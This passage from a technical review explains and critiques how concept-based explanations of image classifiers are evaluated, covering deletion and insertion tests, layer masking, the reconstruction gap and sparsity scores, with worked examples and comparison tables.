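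Measuring removal in pixels does not always give the more informative explanation a better result. If the evidence were spread evenly over the bird, both methods would produce the same line. Vielhaben and colleagues warn that a method can produce a very steep drop by putting the whole object into one concept, although such an explanation adds nothing to a heatmap. They saw this with PCA and with a version of MCD that forces its subspaces to be at right angles. In tests on a ResNet50 and ten ImageNet classes, accuracy under both methods stopped falling after the first concept. In a photograph of a golden retriever, neither method separated the head from the fur. Among the methods that found several relevant concepts, standard MCD had the steepest curve, ahead of a K-means version and ACE.

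ACE has no importance scores for individual images, so it had to use one order of concepts for the whole class, while MCD could use a different order for each image. Part of MCD's lead may come from this advantage rather than from better concepts.

### Running the network on part of an image

MCD's regions are blocky because MCD enlarges them from the coarse grid of a late layer. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) combines MCD's mathematics with cleaner segments. Its method, HU-MCD, uses the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network, to divide 400 photographs per class into segments. For each photograph, it keeps the finest division in which every segment covers at least 1% of the image. It then clusters the segments by their activations, with as many clusters as the average photograph has segments,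 and builds MCD's subspaces and complement from the clusters.

This requires the network's activations for an irregular piece of a photograph without its surroundings, and preferably without filling in the area around it. HU-MCD adapts layer masking, which Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) designed for this purpose in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Layer masking passes a mask through the network with the image so that each layer can ignore the hidden part.

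A convolutional layer computes each output from a small window of inputs, and at the edge of the mask some windows contain both visible and hidden inputs. Layer masking handles these windows by giving the hidden cells next to the edge the average of their visible neighbours, and repeating this outwards until the filled border is as wide as the window. An output then counts as visible if at least one of its inputs was visible before the filling. Discarding the outputs of these windows would shrink the visible region at every layer until nothing was left, and treating the hidden inputs as zeros would create a sharp artificial edge, to which the network responds strongly.

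Before the final layer, the network normally averages its activations over all locations, but layer masking averages only over the visible ones. If two visible locations have activations of 8 and 6 and two other locations are hidden, layer masking gives an average of 7, while counting the hidden locations as zeros would give 3.5. The average therefore doesn't shrink just because less of the image is visible.

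Balasubramanian and Feizi removed small squares from ImageNet photographs and measured the area under a ResNet50's accuracy curve. With black squares, the area was 0.181 when they removed squares in random order and 0.340 when they removed the most important squares first. A smaller area is better in a deletion test, so the random order would have scored better. They think this happened because scattered black squares resemble a maze or a crossword. With layer masking, the area was 0.577 for the random order and 0.484 for the most-important-first order, so the latter scored better. It also scored better, even with a black fill, when they removed irregular segments that follow the contents of the picture. Concept tests also remove connected segments, so they are probably less prone to this error.

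HU-MCD uses a weaker form of layer masking. Segment Anything's masks follow objects so closely that the averaged border could turn a car tyre into a uniform blob. Grobrügge and colleagues therefore apply the first layer to the unmasked image and start masking after it. In a ResNet50 the first layer's window is seven pixels wide, so it takes in a narrow strip of the surroundings. If a segment covers more than a quarter of the image, they shrink it by the width of the window, because the strip around a large piece of background would otherwise trace the outline of the object in front. Masking after the first layer preserves the shape of small parts but gives up some of the isolation that layer masking was meant to provide.

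### HU-MCD's results

Grobrügge and colleagues named the concept versions of the two tests C-Deletion and C-Insertion. Using 500 validation images, 50 from each of the ten classes in the MCD experiments, they hid or revealed concepts in decreasing order of their contribution to each image and plotted accuracy against the share of pixels hidden. They hid or revealed only concepts present in at least 75% of the images, which keeps the averages meaningful but leaves rarer concepts untested.

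HU-MCD beat both ACE and MCD on deletion. On insertion, its lead over MCD was smaller, and at times the two had comparable accuracy. ACE's insertion curve was close to the curve for a random order, which Grobrügge and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of starting from a fully hidden image.

That is hard to reconcile with ACE's original result, in which the top five concepts restored most of the accuracy. The networks and classes were different, but counting pixels instead of concepts may also explain part of the discrepancy. If ACE's highest-ranked concepts tend to be large, revealing five of them uncovers much of the photograph. The ranking would then look good when counted by concept but no better than chance when counted by pixels. ACE also used a single order for each class again, which could have contributed to the poor result.

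Some of HU-MCD's lead over ACE and MCD may also come from how the methods hide regions. Kumar and Ahuja point out that ACE deleted concepts with grey, MCD with inpainting and HU-MCD with masking. Grobrügge and colleagues kept to the original implementations of ACE and MCD in their comparison. Kumar and Ahuja measured faithfulness without deleting anything and found HU-MCD ahead of MCD only when both had few concepts.

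### What else changes when a concept is hidden

Size affects the ranking of concepts as well as the comparison of methods, because hiding a large region usually removes more evidence than hiding a small one. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) tests PixelSHAP, which hides objects in a photograph, asks a model a question about the picture and measures how much the answer changes. GPT-4o had written each photograph's question about one particular object, which was the target. Choosing the largest object found the target 23% of the time, yet hiding the largest object changed the answers by 23.7 points on average. PixelSHAP, with masks cut exactly to the object's shape, found the target in 49% to 60% of cases, depending on the model, but hiding its choices changed the answers by a similar 20.7 to 24.8 points, so the size of the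 change hardly distinguished good choices from bad ones.

*OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to list the concepts in a photograph, a segmentation model to find them and an inpainting network to erase them one at a time. When choosing the three most influential concepts for each classifier, Russo and colleagues adjusted the importance scores for size. For one version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, removing one, two and three of these concepts cut accuracy from 69% to 23%, 11% and 7% respectively. Accuracy is again plotted against the number of concepts removed, so the curve doesn't show how much of each image was erased.

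Concepts that share pixels create another problem. In one example from *OCCAM*, erasing "macaw", "parrot" or "plumage" greatly lowered the score for the class "macaw", but erasing "beak" or "eye" barely lowered it. According to an automatically written summary, this suggests that the classifier does not rely mainly on the beak and eyes. But erasing the macaw also erases its beak and eyes, along with far more of the picture. The large drop could come from the plumage, the combination of parts or just the area removed.

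In ACE's test, every pixel lies in three segments, one for each scale, and may therefore belong to up to three concepts. Removing one concept may hide part of another, whose effect then looks too small when it is removed later. MCD avoids this overlap by assigning each location to a single concept, but a location where beak and plumage are almost equally active then goes entirely to one of them.

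As in the heatmap tests, a mask's shape can also reveal the object it hides. Concept tests are more prone to this problem because good segments follow the edges of real objects.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested whether a mask's outline helps the network recognise the hidden object. They covered the main object with a mask of its exact shape, then with a scrambled version made by moving each quarter of the mask to the opposite corner. Scrambling kept the hidden area the same but destroyed the outline. If the outline helps the network, the gap in accuracy between the two masks should be smaller. With black or grey fill, the gap was much smaller than with layer masking for sunglasses and obelisks, which have distinctive shapes and are often black or grey themselves. A deletion test would underestimate the importance of such a concept, because the network still recognises it after it is masked.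 The fill can also cause the opposite error. The network often classified a blacked-out prairie grouse as a black grouse, which makes the bird's own features look more important than they may be.

Covering an object with a rectangle hides its outline but often covers its neighbours too. In Goldshmidt's experiment, plain rectangles changed GPT-4o's answers more than exact masks did (30.3 points against 24.8) but found the right object less often (53% against 58%). Rectangles that left neighbouring objects visible found it most often (61%) and changed the answers by 27.6 points. Choosing by the size of the change alone would have favoured the plain rectangle, the least accurate of the three.

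Inpainting leaves no obvious outline, but it may restore the concept, like the snow behind the husky. Russo and colleagues checked their edited images with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two image collections and is zero when they match. They obtained 0.76 and 1.20 on two datasets and concluded that visual damage did not cause the drops. The low values show that the edited collections looked natural overall, but not that the concept was gone, since painting it back perfectly would also give a low distance.

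All these tests also depend on the segments. ACE's fast segmentation sometimes produces meaningless pieces, and Grobrügge and colleagues acknowledge that errors remain with Segment Anything. Even a perfect segment can't isolate a concept that is a property of a region, as many concepts are. *ConceptScope* (2025) notes that HU-MCD typically finds concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky" but struggles with textures, colours and subtypes such as military aircraft. Hiding the hornbill's beak removes its colour, shape and texture together, so a fall in the score can't show that "yellow beak" describes the cause better than "curved beak".

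A more selective edit, such as a shift in hue, could remove the yellow and leave the beak in place. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) choose among seven ways of altering a region, including a hue shift, blur and a white fill. For each image, they encode the original and every altered version with a vision-language model, and keep the version whose difference from the original best matches the concept's name. The choice depends on how well this second model represents the concept. The method also alters about 7% of the image's patches whatever the concept is. This keeps size from dominating the scores, but a mask for a small beak may cover part of the head, and one for the plumage will leave most of it visible.

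## How can a concept be removed from or added to the network's internal activations?

A concept-space test changes a concept's coefficient inside the network instead of editing the photograph, so it can separate properties that share the same pixels. For example, it can set the coefficient for "yellow" to zero without changing the one for "curved bill", provided the extraction method found them as two separate concepts. The test needs only a baseline value for the coefficient, almost always zero, rather than a fill for removed pixels.

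Fel and colleagues ran such a test on CRAFT. For each photograph, CRAFT keeps the concept vectors V fixed and finds the non-negative coefficients u that bring uVᵀ as close as possible to the activations a. They then set a concept's coefficient to zero, ran the head g on the rebuilt activations and recorded the logit, the raw class score before conversion to probabilities. The encoder runs only once per photograph, so the test takes little compute when the head is small.

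Fel and colleagues tested whether Sobol indices or TCAV scores rank concepts better. They used a ResNet50 and 100,000 ImageNet photographs, and repeated the test with five random seeds. With the Sobol ranking, the logit fell faster when they removed concepts and rose faster when they added them than with the TCAV ranking. The result was the same when they replaced NMF with PCA and two other extraction methods.

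### C-Deletion, C-Insertion and C-μFidelity

In 2023 Fel and colleagues generalized the test to any method that rebuilds activations as uVᵀ and to any importance score. They defined three measures, all adapted from tests of heatmaps.

C-Deletion sets a photograph's concept coefficients to zero one at a time, starting with the most important concept, and records the network's output after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and a smaller area is better. C-Insertion starts with every coefficient at zero and restores them in the same order, so a larger area is better.

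C-μFidelity removes random groups of concepts instead of following a ranking. For each group S of m concepts, it compares the total importance that the explanation gave the group with the drop in output when the whole group is missing. The score is the correlation between the two over many groups:

C-μFidelity = corr( Σφᵢ for i in S, g(uVᵀ) − g(u₋ₛVᵀ) ),

where φᵢ is the importance of concept i and u₋ₛ is the coefficient list with the members of S at zero. C-Deletion and C-Insertion depend only on the order of the importance scores, while C-μFidelity also depends on their sizes.

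### A worked example

Suppose a photograph has three concepts and the head is linear, with no constant term. The concepts contribute 3.0, 1.0 and −0.5 to the class score, which is therefore 3.5. The negative contribution might come from "webbed feet", for example, which counts against "hornbill". Deleting the concepts in this order takes the score from 3.5 to 0.5, then −0.5, then 0. The score rises at the last step because that step removes a negative contribution.

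With the trapezoid rule, the area is (1.75 + 0.5 − 0.5 + 0) / 3, or about 0.58. This calculation divides by the number of steps but not by the starting score, so the area can be greater than 1 or less than 0, unlike the areas for probabilities. The table compares this order with two others.

| Order (by contribution) | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
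|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 1.0, −0.5 | 3.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0 | 0.58 | 0, 3.0, 4.0, 3.5 | 2.92 |
| 1.0, 3.0, −0.5 | 3.5, 2.5, −0.5, 0 | 1.25 | 0, 1.0, 4.0, 3.5 | 2.25 |
| −0.5, 1.0, 3.0 | 3.5, 4.0, 3.0, 0 | 2.92 | 0, −0.5, 0.5, 3.5 | 0.58 |

Swapping the first two concepts more than doubles the deletion area and lowers the insertion area from 2.92 to 2.25. The two areas add up to 3.5 in every row because the head is linear, so the contributions of the removed and remaining concepts always sum to 3.5. Deletion and insertion can rank heatmaps differently, but when the head is linear and the output is the logit, they always rank concept orderings the same way, so reporting both adds no information.

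C-μFidelity can distinguish between two explanations that get the same C-Deletion score. One explanation gives three concepts importances of 3.0, 1.0 and −0.5, and another gives them 1.0, 0.9 and 0. Both rank the concepts correctly, so both get the best possible deletion area of 0.58. If we remove one concept at a time, the output drops by 3.0, 1.0 and −0.5. The first explanation's correlation with these drops is exactly 1, while the second's is about 0.87 because it gives the first two concepts almost equal importance.

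### Four importance scores that always tie

Splitting the network just before its last layer, at what researchers call the penultimate layer, leaves a linear head, as in the example. Fel and colleagues proved that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE then all achieve the best possible score on all three measures. (RISE, introduced earlier as a heatmap method, here scales the coefficients at random instead of hiding pixels.)

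The proof starts from the formula for the class score. If w contains the class weights and b is the constant term, the rebuilt activations give

g(uVᵀ) = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k + b, with cᵢ = uᵢ(vᵢ·w).

Each concept therefore has a fixed contribution cᵢ, regardless of the others. As in the first hornbill example, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all equal this contribution because the head is linear. Fel and colleagues derive half this value for Integrated Gradients, which doesn't affect the ranking. RISE averages the output over trials that keep concept i and multiply the others by random factors with a mean of one half. This gives b + (c₁ + … + c_k + cᵢ)/2, which increases with cᵢ, so RISE ranks the concepts in the same order as the other three methods.

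Removing concepts from largest to smallest contribution is also the best order, because it gives the lowest possible score after any number of deletions. After n deletions, the score is the original minus the contributions of the n removed concepts, and this order ensures that those are the n largest. Fel and colleagues make this argument using matroids, mathematical structures on which picking the best remaining item at each step always leads to the best overall set. For C-μFidelity, the drop in output is the sum of the removed contributions, so importances equal to the contributions correlate perfectly with it. RISE's importances are the contributions rescaled, with a constant added, which leaves the correlation at 1.

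The test therefore can't show which of the four methods is better at this layer, because they produce the same ranking for every photograph. Reporting that one of them reached the best score only confirms that the code works. The theorem doesn't establish that the concepts are good either, because the four methods would still rank the vectors in V in the best order if those vectors were random directions that no person could name.

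Methods outside this group can do worse. Suppose the coefficients are 3, 0.5 and 1 and the gradients are 1, 2 and −0.5, which gives the same contributions as before. The plain gradient ranks the second concept first because the score is most sensitive to it, even though this photograph contains little of it. This ranking has a deletion area of 1.25 (second row of the table). SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the coefficients, produces the same ranking because noise doesn't change the gradient of a linear function. VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients, which is zero for every concept, so it can't rank them.

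Sobol indices have a different weakness. With a linear head, they are proportional to the square of each contribution, so they ignore its sign. If the contributions were 3, 1 and −2, Sobol indices would rank the third concept second, and deleting it would raise the score. The deletion area would be 0.33, compared with −0.67 for the best order. A concept that strongly lowers the class score is important in one sense, so whether this is a fault depends on the question being asked. C-Deletion, however, only rewards giving high ranks to concepts that raise the score.

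CRAFT's comparison of Sobol indices with TCAV also looks less impressive if the head was linear, because TCAV then gives every concept that favours the class the same score of 1, as it did with the beak and the foliage. Almost any score that uses the size of each concept's contribution should do better.

### Splitting the network earlier

The proof fails when nonlinear layers follow the split, because a concept's effect then depends on which other concepts are still present. Fel and colleagues tested eight importance methods after each of four blocks of a ResNet50, on ten ImageNet classes. On average, all three measures improved towards the end of the network. They concluded that the last layer is the best place to extract concepts and estimate their importance.

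Several methods are mathematically certain to reach the best possible score once only a linear layer remains, which partly explains why the averages are best there. Estimating importance may also be harder in earlier blocks, where the head contains more layers and its gradients are noisier. The concepts and their reconstruction accuracy also vary between blocks, so a better C-Deletion score at the last block could come from better importance estimates or from concepts that are easier to rank.

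Early layers are still worth explaining despite this result, because a concept such as "yellow" may exist as a separate direction only in an early block, before the network has combined it with shape. The deletion test is also more informative for those layers, because the importance methods are no longer guaranteed to tie.

### The reconstruction gap

A C-Deletion curve starts from the network's output for the rebuilt activations, g(uVᵀ), rather than from its original output, g(a). The two outputs differ whenever the concepts leave out something the head uses, and this difference is the reconstruction gap.

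In the earlier example of MCD, the hornbill photograph had a score of 7.3, of which the two concepts supplied 6.3. Its C-Deletion curve would start at 6.3 and its C-Insertion curve would end there, so neither test would include the remaining 1.0. If the network also gave the photograph a score of 7.0 for "toucan", and rebuilding left that score unchanged, the real prediction would be "hornbill" but the prediction at the start of the test would be "toucan", so the test would rank the concepts behind a prediction that the network didn't make.

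With a linear head, the test can subtract each deleted concept from the original activations instead of rebuilding the activations from the concepts. This keeps the part of the activations that the concepts miss. It adds the same amount to every point on the curve, which now starts at 7.3 and ends at 1.0, the part of the score that no concept explains. The ranking of importance methods stays the same.

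The gap does little harm when a test compares importance methods on one set of concepts, because all the curves start at the same point. Comparing different sets is riskier. Suppose two sets have three concepts each. The first rebuilds the activations well, and deleting its concepts one at a time lowers the network's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.40, 0.20 and 0. The second rebuilds them poorly, and the accuracy falls from 0.40 to 0.20, 0.10 and 0. Each of the first two deletions halves the accuracy in both cases, but the areas under the deletion curves are 0.33 and 0.17. A lower area counts as better, so the worse reconstruction gets the better score. A set that captured nothing would score better still, because its accuracy would be near zero from the start.

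Kim, Han and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *Decompose the Model* when they compared three ways of extracting concepts from a ResNet50: dictionary learning, a sparse autoencoder, and bisecting K-means, which repeatedly splits clusters of activations in two. In an early block, their preferred method, bisecting K-means, had the best insertion curve, but its accuracy fell slowly during deletion. They attribute the slow fall to its starting accuracy, which was the highest of the three.

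They therefore compared the methods by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. This would help in the example above, because a set of concepts that captured nothing would score about zero instead of getting the best score. But the difference still depends on both how well the concepts rebuild the activations and how well the importance scores rank those concepts. Reporting the accuracy with the original and the rebuilt activations next to the curve would separate the two. *FACE* (2025), which introduces another concept-extraction method, measures the gap directly.

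Bisecting K-means had the best difference score in most blocks, but the sparse autoencoder scored better in the last ones. Kim and colleagues found the autoencoder's concepts more ambiguous, based on the three most important ones for a photograph of a grasshopper. This judgement concerns plausibility and rests on one example, and it doesn't count against the autoencoder's faithfulness.

### Tests between layers

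Kim and colleagues also introduced Generalized Integrated Gradients (GIG) to find which concepts in an earlier layer produce a concept in a later one, such as "dog nose". GIG applies Integrated Gradients to the earlier layer's coefficients but replaces the class score with the strength of the later concept. If the later concept is a class in the output layer, GIG is the same as ordinary Integrated Gradients.

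The deletion and insertion tests can be adapted in the same way. The researchers removed early concepts in order of their GIG scores and measured how strongly the later layer's activations still pointed in the "dog nose" direction. Because a nose may fill less than a tenth of the picture, they recorded only the response at the location where it was strongest and divided it by its original value. They did this for the five most important later concepts in each of 20 random photographs.

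During deletion, the response fell much faster with the GIG ranking than with a random one, and during insertion it rose faster. Some insertion curves climbed above 1 before returning to it. Kim and colleagues explain that this happens because the GIG ranking inserts all the helpful concepts before any harmful ones, as in the first row of the table, where the score reaches 4.0 before settling at 3.5. The experiment shows that GIG scores carry information about how layers depend on each other, but not that GIG is better than simpler scores, since GIG was compared only with a random order and 20 photographs is a small sample.

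### Comparing importance scores on the same concepts

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao et al., 2025) closes the reconstruction gap by building a classifier that makes its predictions from its own concepts. It inserts a sparse autoencoder between two layers and passes only the reconstructed activations to the head, so the curve starts from the classifier's actual output. The reconstruction error now lowers the classifier's accuracy instead, though by under 3% on ImageNet. The explanations describe this new classifier, not the one it was built from.

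The rest of the classifier is a B-cos network, whose weights depend on the input. For any single input, its layers together amount to one matrix multiplication, so each class score is an exact sum of concept contributions, even when the autoencoder is in an early layer. FaCT uses these contributions as its importance scores.

In a B-cos network, contributions that add up exactly to the score do not guarantee a good deletion curve. Removing a concept changes the head's input, which also changes the weights that determined every other contribution. In the linear example, removing the concept lowered the score by exactly its contribution of 3.0, but in a B-cos network the score may fall by more or less than the contribution. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore still needed to test the ranking by removing concepts.

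The FaCT paper compares FaCT's contributions with the plain gradient and Sobol indices. Each comparison uses the same concepts from the same layer, because differences in the number of concepts or in how evenly the importance is spread could otherwise distort the result. The test used eight photographs from each of 50 random ImageNet classes and was run on a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-50. Removing concepts in the order of FaCT's contributions lowered the logit and the accuracy fastest, by the widest margin in early layers.

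The baselines were fairly weak, since neither the plain gradient nor the Sobol index is among the four methods that the theorem favours for a linear head. The Sobol indices were also rougher estimates than in CRAFT. CRAFT used a sample setting of 32 for its 25 concepts, but computation limited Parchami-Araghi and colleagues to a setting of 4 for their 8,192 to 16,384 concepts, which still took more than 32,000 runs per photograph. The result is good evidence that FaCT's contributions are more practical than Sobol indices for large sets of concepts, but it doesn't show how they would compare with occlusion or Integrated Gradients.

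In the early layers, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues traced this to a small set of "always-on" concepts that were active in every photograph. Removing one of these concepts damages every prediction. The researchers suspect that the concepts represent the average activation, which the autoencoder needs to rebuild any image.

A ranking that puts these always-on concepts first correctly identifies what the classifier relies on, but it doesn't help explain why one photograph is classified as a hornbill and another as a zebra. The researchers therefore repeated the test without deleting them. The sudden collapse disappeared, and FaCT's contributions still had the steepest curves, so its lead didn't depend on finding those few concepts.

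Using zero as the baseline contributes to this. If removing a concept meant setting its coefficient to its average instead, removing a concept with nearly the same coefficient in every photograph would have little effect. Kumar and Ahuja object more generally that setting a coefficient to zero doesn't cleanly remove the concept.

### Scores with the same name

A C-Deletion score has little meaning without the conventions behind it. The table shows how five of these works differ.

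| Work | What the curve records | Better result for deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues, CRAFT | logit | lower curve |
| Fel and colleagues, 2023 | network's output | smaller area under the curve |
| Kim and colleagues | accuracy | smaller area under the curve |
| Parchami-Araghi and colleagues | logit and accuracy | steeper fall |
| *FACE* | drop in accuracy | larger drop |

The choice between logit, probability and accuracy can reverse a ranking. Suppose a classifier has two classes, hornbill and toucan. "Large beak" adds 3 to both scores, "black plumage" adds 1 to the hornbill score alone, and the toucan score has a constant term of 0.5. A photograph with both concepts scores 4 for hornbill and 3.5 for toucan, so the probability of hornbill is 0.62.

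Deleting "large beak" cuts the hornbill logit from 4 to 1, but the toucan logit falls by the same amount, so the probability stays at 0.62. Deleting "black plumage" lowers the hornbill logit only to 3, but the probability falls to 0.38 and the prediction changes to "toucan". The beak therefore matters more when measured by the logit, but less than the plumage when measured by probability or accuracy. The optimality theorem uses the logit, so the four methods it covers would rank the beak first and do badly on a curve that records accuracy.

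Deletion scores also differ in whether higher or lower is better. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) introduces LAD, a method that ties its concepts to words, and tests it on a DenseNet-121 that recognises diseases in photographs of the retina. Higher C-Deletion scores are better in this paper, whereas lower is better when the score is an area under the deletion curve. LAD scored 0.954, ahead of FACE at 0.863, CRAFT at 0.850 and ICE at 0.455. All four methods scored 0.980 on C-Insertion, so only deletion separated them on this task.

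LAD's results also show how much the score depends on the concepts. When the researchers replaced its word-based coefficients with ones learned by ordinary NMF, C-Deletion fell from 0.902 to 0.507 in one experiment, while accuracy didn't change. The score also improved steadily with more concepts per class, so they used 25 to match the methods they were comparing. Scores for explanations with different numbers of concepts are therefore hard to compare, even within one study.

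The main text by Fel and colleagues describes C-Insertion as adding concepts in "increasing order of importance", but their proof sorts them from most to least important. The proof must be right, since otherwise a large area would indicate a poor ranking. In the worked example, adding the least important concept first gives the correct ranking an area of 0.58, the worst possible score.

Finally, some tests called "C-insertion" or "C-deletion" change the photograph's pixels instead of the network's internal activations. HU-MCD's C-Deletion hides a concept's pixels. *COMiX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) uses both names for ordinary insertion and deletion, which add or remove individual pixels in the order of a heatmap. COMiX classifies a photograph by matching parts of it to training images. It reports a 48.82% improvement in C-insertion, with a score of 0.7365 against 0.4949 for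 the best heatmap method in the comparison. On C-deletion, it had the worst score of the seven methods, 0.1214 against 0.1096 for the best. The other six methods' scores came from an earlier paper that explained a different classifier, so part of the difference may come from the classifiers rather than the explanations.

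## What does a sparsity score add?

An explanation could divide the hornbill score among 25 concepts, rank all of them correctly, and still be too long for anyone to use. Some papers therefore report a sparsity score next to C-Insertion and C-Deletion. They use the word "sparsity" for three different things:

- Few concepts are active in each image, so most of its concept coefficients are zero.
- A few concepts hold most of the importance.
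- A few pixels hold most of the weight in a heatmap.

The sparsity of the coefficients and the sparsity of the concepts' importance can differ completely. Suppose a method describes a class with 20 concepts and assigns one of them to each photograph. The coefficients are as sparse as they can be, but if each concept covers a twentieth of the photographs and matters equally, importance for the class is spread evenly over all 20. In the opposite case, every photograph contains a little of all 20 concepts but a single one decides the prediction, so the coefficients are dense and the importance is concentrated in one concept.

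### Three formulas

The simplest sparsity measure is the share of an image's coefficients that are zero. If m of the k coefficients are nonzero, the share is 1 − m/k. This measure ignores the size of nonzero coefficients, so a coefficient of 0.001 counts as much as one of 5.

The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income, takes the size of the values into account. Prasad Chalasani and colleagues applied it to explanations in 2020. It ignores the signs of the n importances and sorts them from the smallest, x₁, to the largest, xₙ:

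Gini = Σ (2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ).

For importances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the multipliers are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The numerator is −0.3 − 0.1 + 0.2 + 1.8 = 1.6 and the denominator is 4 × 1, so the Gini index is 0.40.

The PQ-index comes from research on removing unneeded weights from networks. For d values w, it is 1 − d^(1/q − 1/p)‖w‖ₚ/‖w‖_q, and with the usual choice of p = 1 and q = 2 this becomes

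PQ = 1 − (|w₁| + … + |w_d|) / (√d × √(w₁² + … + w_d²)).

| Values | Share of zeros | Gini index | PQ-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The last row has the highest possible scores for four values. For n values, the maximum is 1 − 1/n for the share of zeros and the Gini index, and 1 − 1/√n for the PQ-index. An explanation that relies on a single concept therefore has a Gini index of 0.75 if the list contains four concepts and 0.96 if it contains 25.

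This makes scores from lists of different lengths hard to compare. If we add 21 concepts with no importance to the second row of the table, the reader still has the same four concepts to consider, but the Gini index rises from 0.40 to 0.90. Dividing each score by the maximum for its list length doesn't solve the problem, since the result still rises from 0.53 to 0.94. Multiplying n by 1 − Gini works better because it gives the number of equally important concepts that would produce the same score, which is 2.4 for both lists.

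The Gini index also depends on how a method scores importance. In the first hornbill example, the beak contributed 6 and the foliage 0.3. These contributions give a Gini index of 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two concepts. The Sobol indices for the same two concepts give 0.498, and TCAV's equal scores give 0.

### Sparse coefficients

Fel and colleagues measured the sparsity of the coefficients in their 2023 comparison of PCA, NMF and K-means. Their text defines sparsity as the share of coefficients that are not zero, but their table evidently reports the share that are zero. It lists 0.95 for K-means and 0 for PCA on all three networks. K-means gives each input exactly one concept, so 19 of the 20 coefficients are zero, which matches 0.95. PCA hardly ever produces a coefficient of exactly zero, which matches its score of 0.

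NMF's sparsity score was 0.44 on a ResNet50, 0.64 on MobileNetV2 and 0.68 on EfficientNetV2. With 20 concepts, about 11, 7 and 6 of them, respectively, would be active in an average image.

Extreme sparsity limits what an explanation can describe. A method that allows only one concept per image cannot describe a bird as a combination of a yellow beak and black plumage. This helps explain why K-means had the largest reconstruction error on every network and why Fel and colleagues chose NMF.

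Sivaprasad and colleagues applied the PQ-index to the features of the network underneath COMiX, not to concept importances. That network, a B-cos version of a vision transformer, had sparser features than a standard vision transformer on all five datasets. For example, it scored 0.52 against the standard network's 0.42 on photographs of bird species, 0.26 against 0.21 on pets, and 0.65 against 0.63 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object.

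A PQ-index of x is the score we would get if a share (1 − x)² of the features were equally active and the rest were zero. The bird scores therefore correspond to 23% of the features for COMiX and 34% for the standard network, a modest difference. These scores don't measure how short COMiX's explanations are, because the user chooses how many features an explanation includes.

### Why sparsity alone proves nothing

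Computing a Gini index requires only the list of importances, not a run of the network, so the score can't show that the list is wrong. Suppose a network recognises hornbills by their beaks, and an explanation gives "foliage" an importance of 1 and 24 other concepts an importance of 0. Its Gini index is 0.96, the best possible score for 25 concepts. A correct explanation that divided the importance between the beak and the plumage would score lower.

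A deletion test would expose the mistake, because removing the foliage would barely change the output. In the simplest case, though, the deletion score already contains the Gini index. Suppose the head is linear with no constant term, no contribution is negative, and the importances equal the contributions. The score that remains after each deletion is then the sum of the smallest contributions, and the same sums determine the Gini index. If S is the full class score,

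deletion area = S(1 − Gini)/2 and insertion area = S(1 + Gini)/2.

If the contributions are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, deleting the largest first lowers the score from 1 to 0.4, then to 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The area under this deletion curve is 0.30, which equals (1 − 0.40)/2, where 0.40 is the Gini index of the contributions.

Two explanations can therefore both rank their concepts perfectly and still get different deletion areas. An explanation whose three concepts each contribute 2 has an area of 3, while one with contributions of 6, 0 and 0 has an area of 1. The second area is lower because a single concept makes the whole contribution, even though both rankings are equally faithful. This matters whenever a study compares methods that extract different concepts.

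The Gini index adds information to the deletion curve when the importances might not match the network's behaviour. The index measures how concentrated the evidence is according to the explanation, while the deletion curve shows how concentrated it is in the network.

### FACE

*FACE* reports all three measures for the same concepts, under the names C-Ins, C-Del and C-Gini. Ordinary NMF minimises only the reconstruction error, which doesn't guarantee that the prediction survives. FACE adds a term that compares the predictions, and minimises

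½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ × KL(p‖q).

Here p stands for the class probabilities that the head computes from A, and q for those it computes from UVᵀ. The number λ sets the weight of the new term. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of p log(p/q) over all classes. It is zero only when p and q are identical.

In the earlier example of the reconstruction gap, rebuilding the activations lowered the hornbill score from 7.3 to 6.3 and left the toucan score at 7.0. If these are the only classes, the probability of "hornbill" falls from 0.57 to 0.33, and the KL divergence is 0.12. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute changes in probability, added up over the classes, never exceed √(2 × KL). Here they add up to 0.49, and the limit is 0.50.

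This guarantee covers the predictions but not the concepts. Even 25 meaningless directions could satisfy it if together they preserved everything the head uses.

The researchers showed that rebuilding a model's activations with ordinary NMF can change its prediction. They took photographs that a ResNet-34 classified correctly and ran the model's head on the rebuilt activations. Accuracy stayed at 100% for every class with FACE, but with CRAFT it fell to 40% for the class "train" in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. ICE also lost accuracy on some classes. A C-Deletion curve for CRAFT would therefore start from a wrong prediction for most of the "train" photographs.

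Rebuilding the activations more accurately did not prevent this. On ImageNet with the ResNet-34, ICE had the lowest reconstruction error (0.296, against 0.451 for CRAFT and 0.497 for FACE) but the highest divergence (0.359, against 0.240 for CRAFT and 0.220 for FACE).

The main comparison used 25 concepts per class and 19,000 correctly classified images from ten ImageNet classes, five COCO classes and four classes of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. C-Ins is the area under the accuracy curve, and C-Del is roughly the average loss of accuracy over the deletions, so higher is better for both. Each cell gives the scores in the order ICE, CRAFT, FACE.

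| Images and network | C-Ins | C-Del | C-Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 0.908, 0.932, 0.969 | 0.484, 0.752, 0.891 | 0.537, 0.835, 0.895 |
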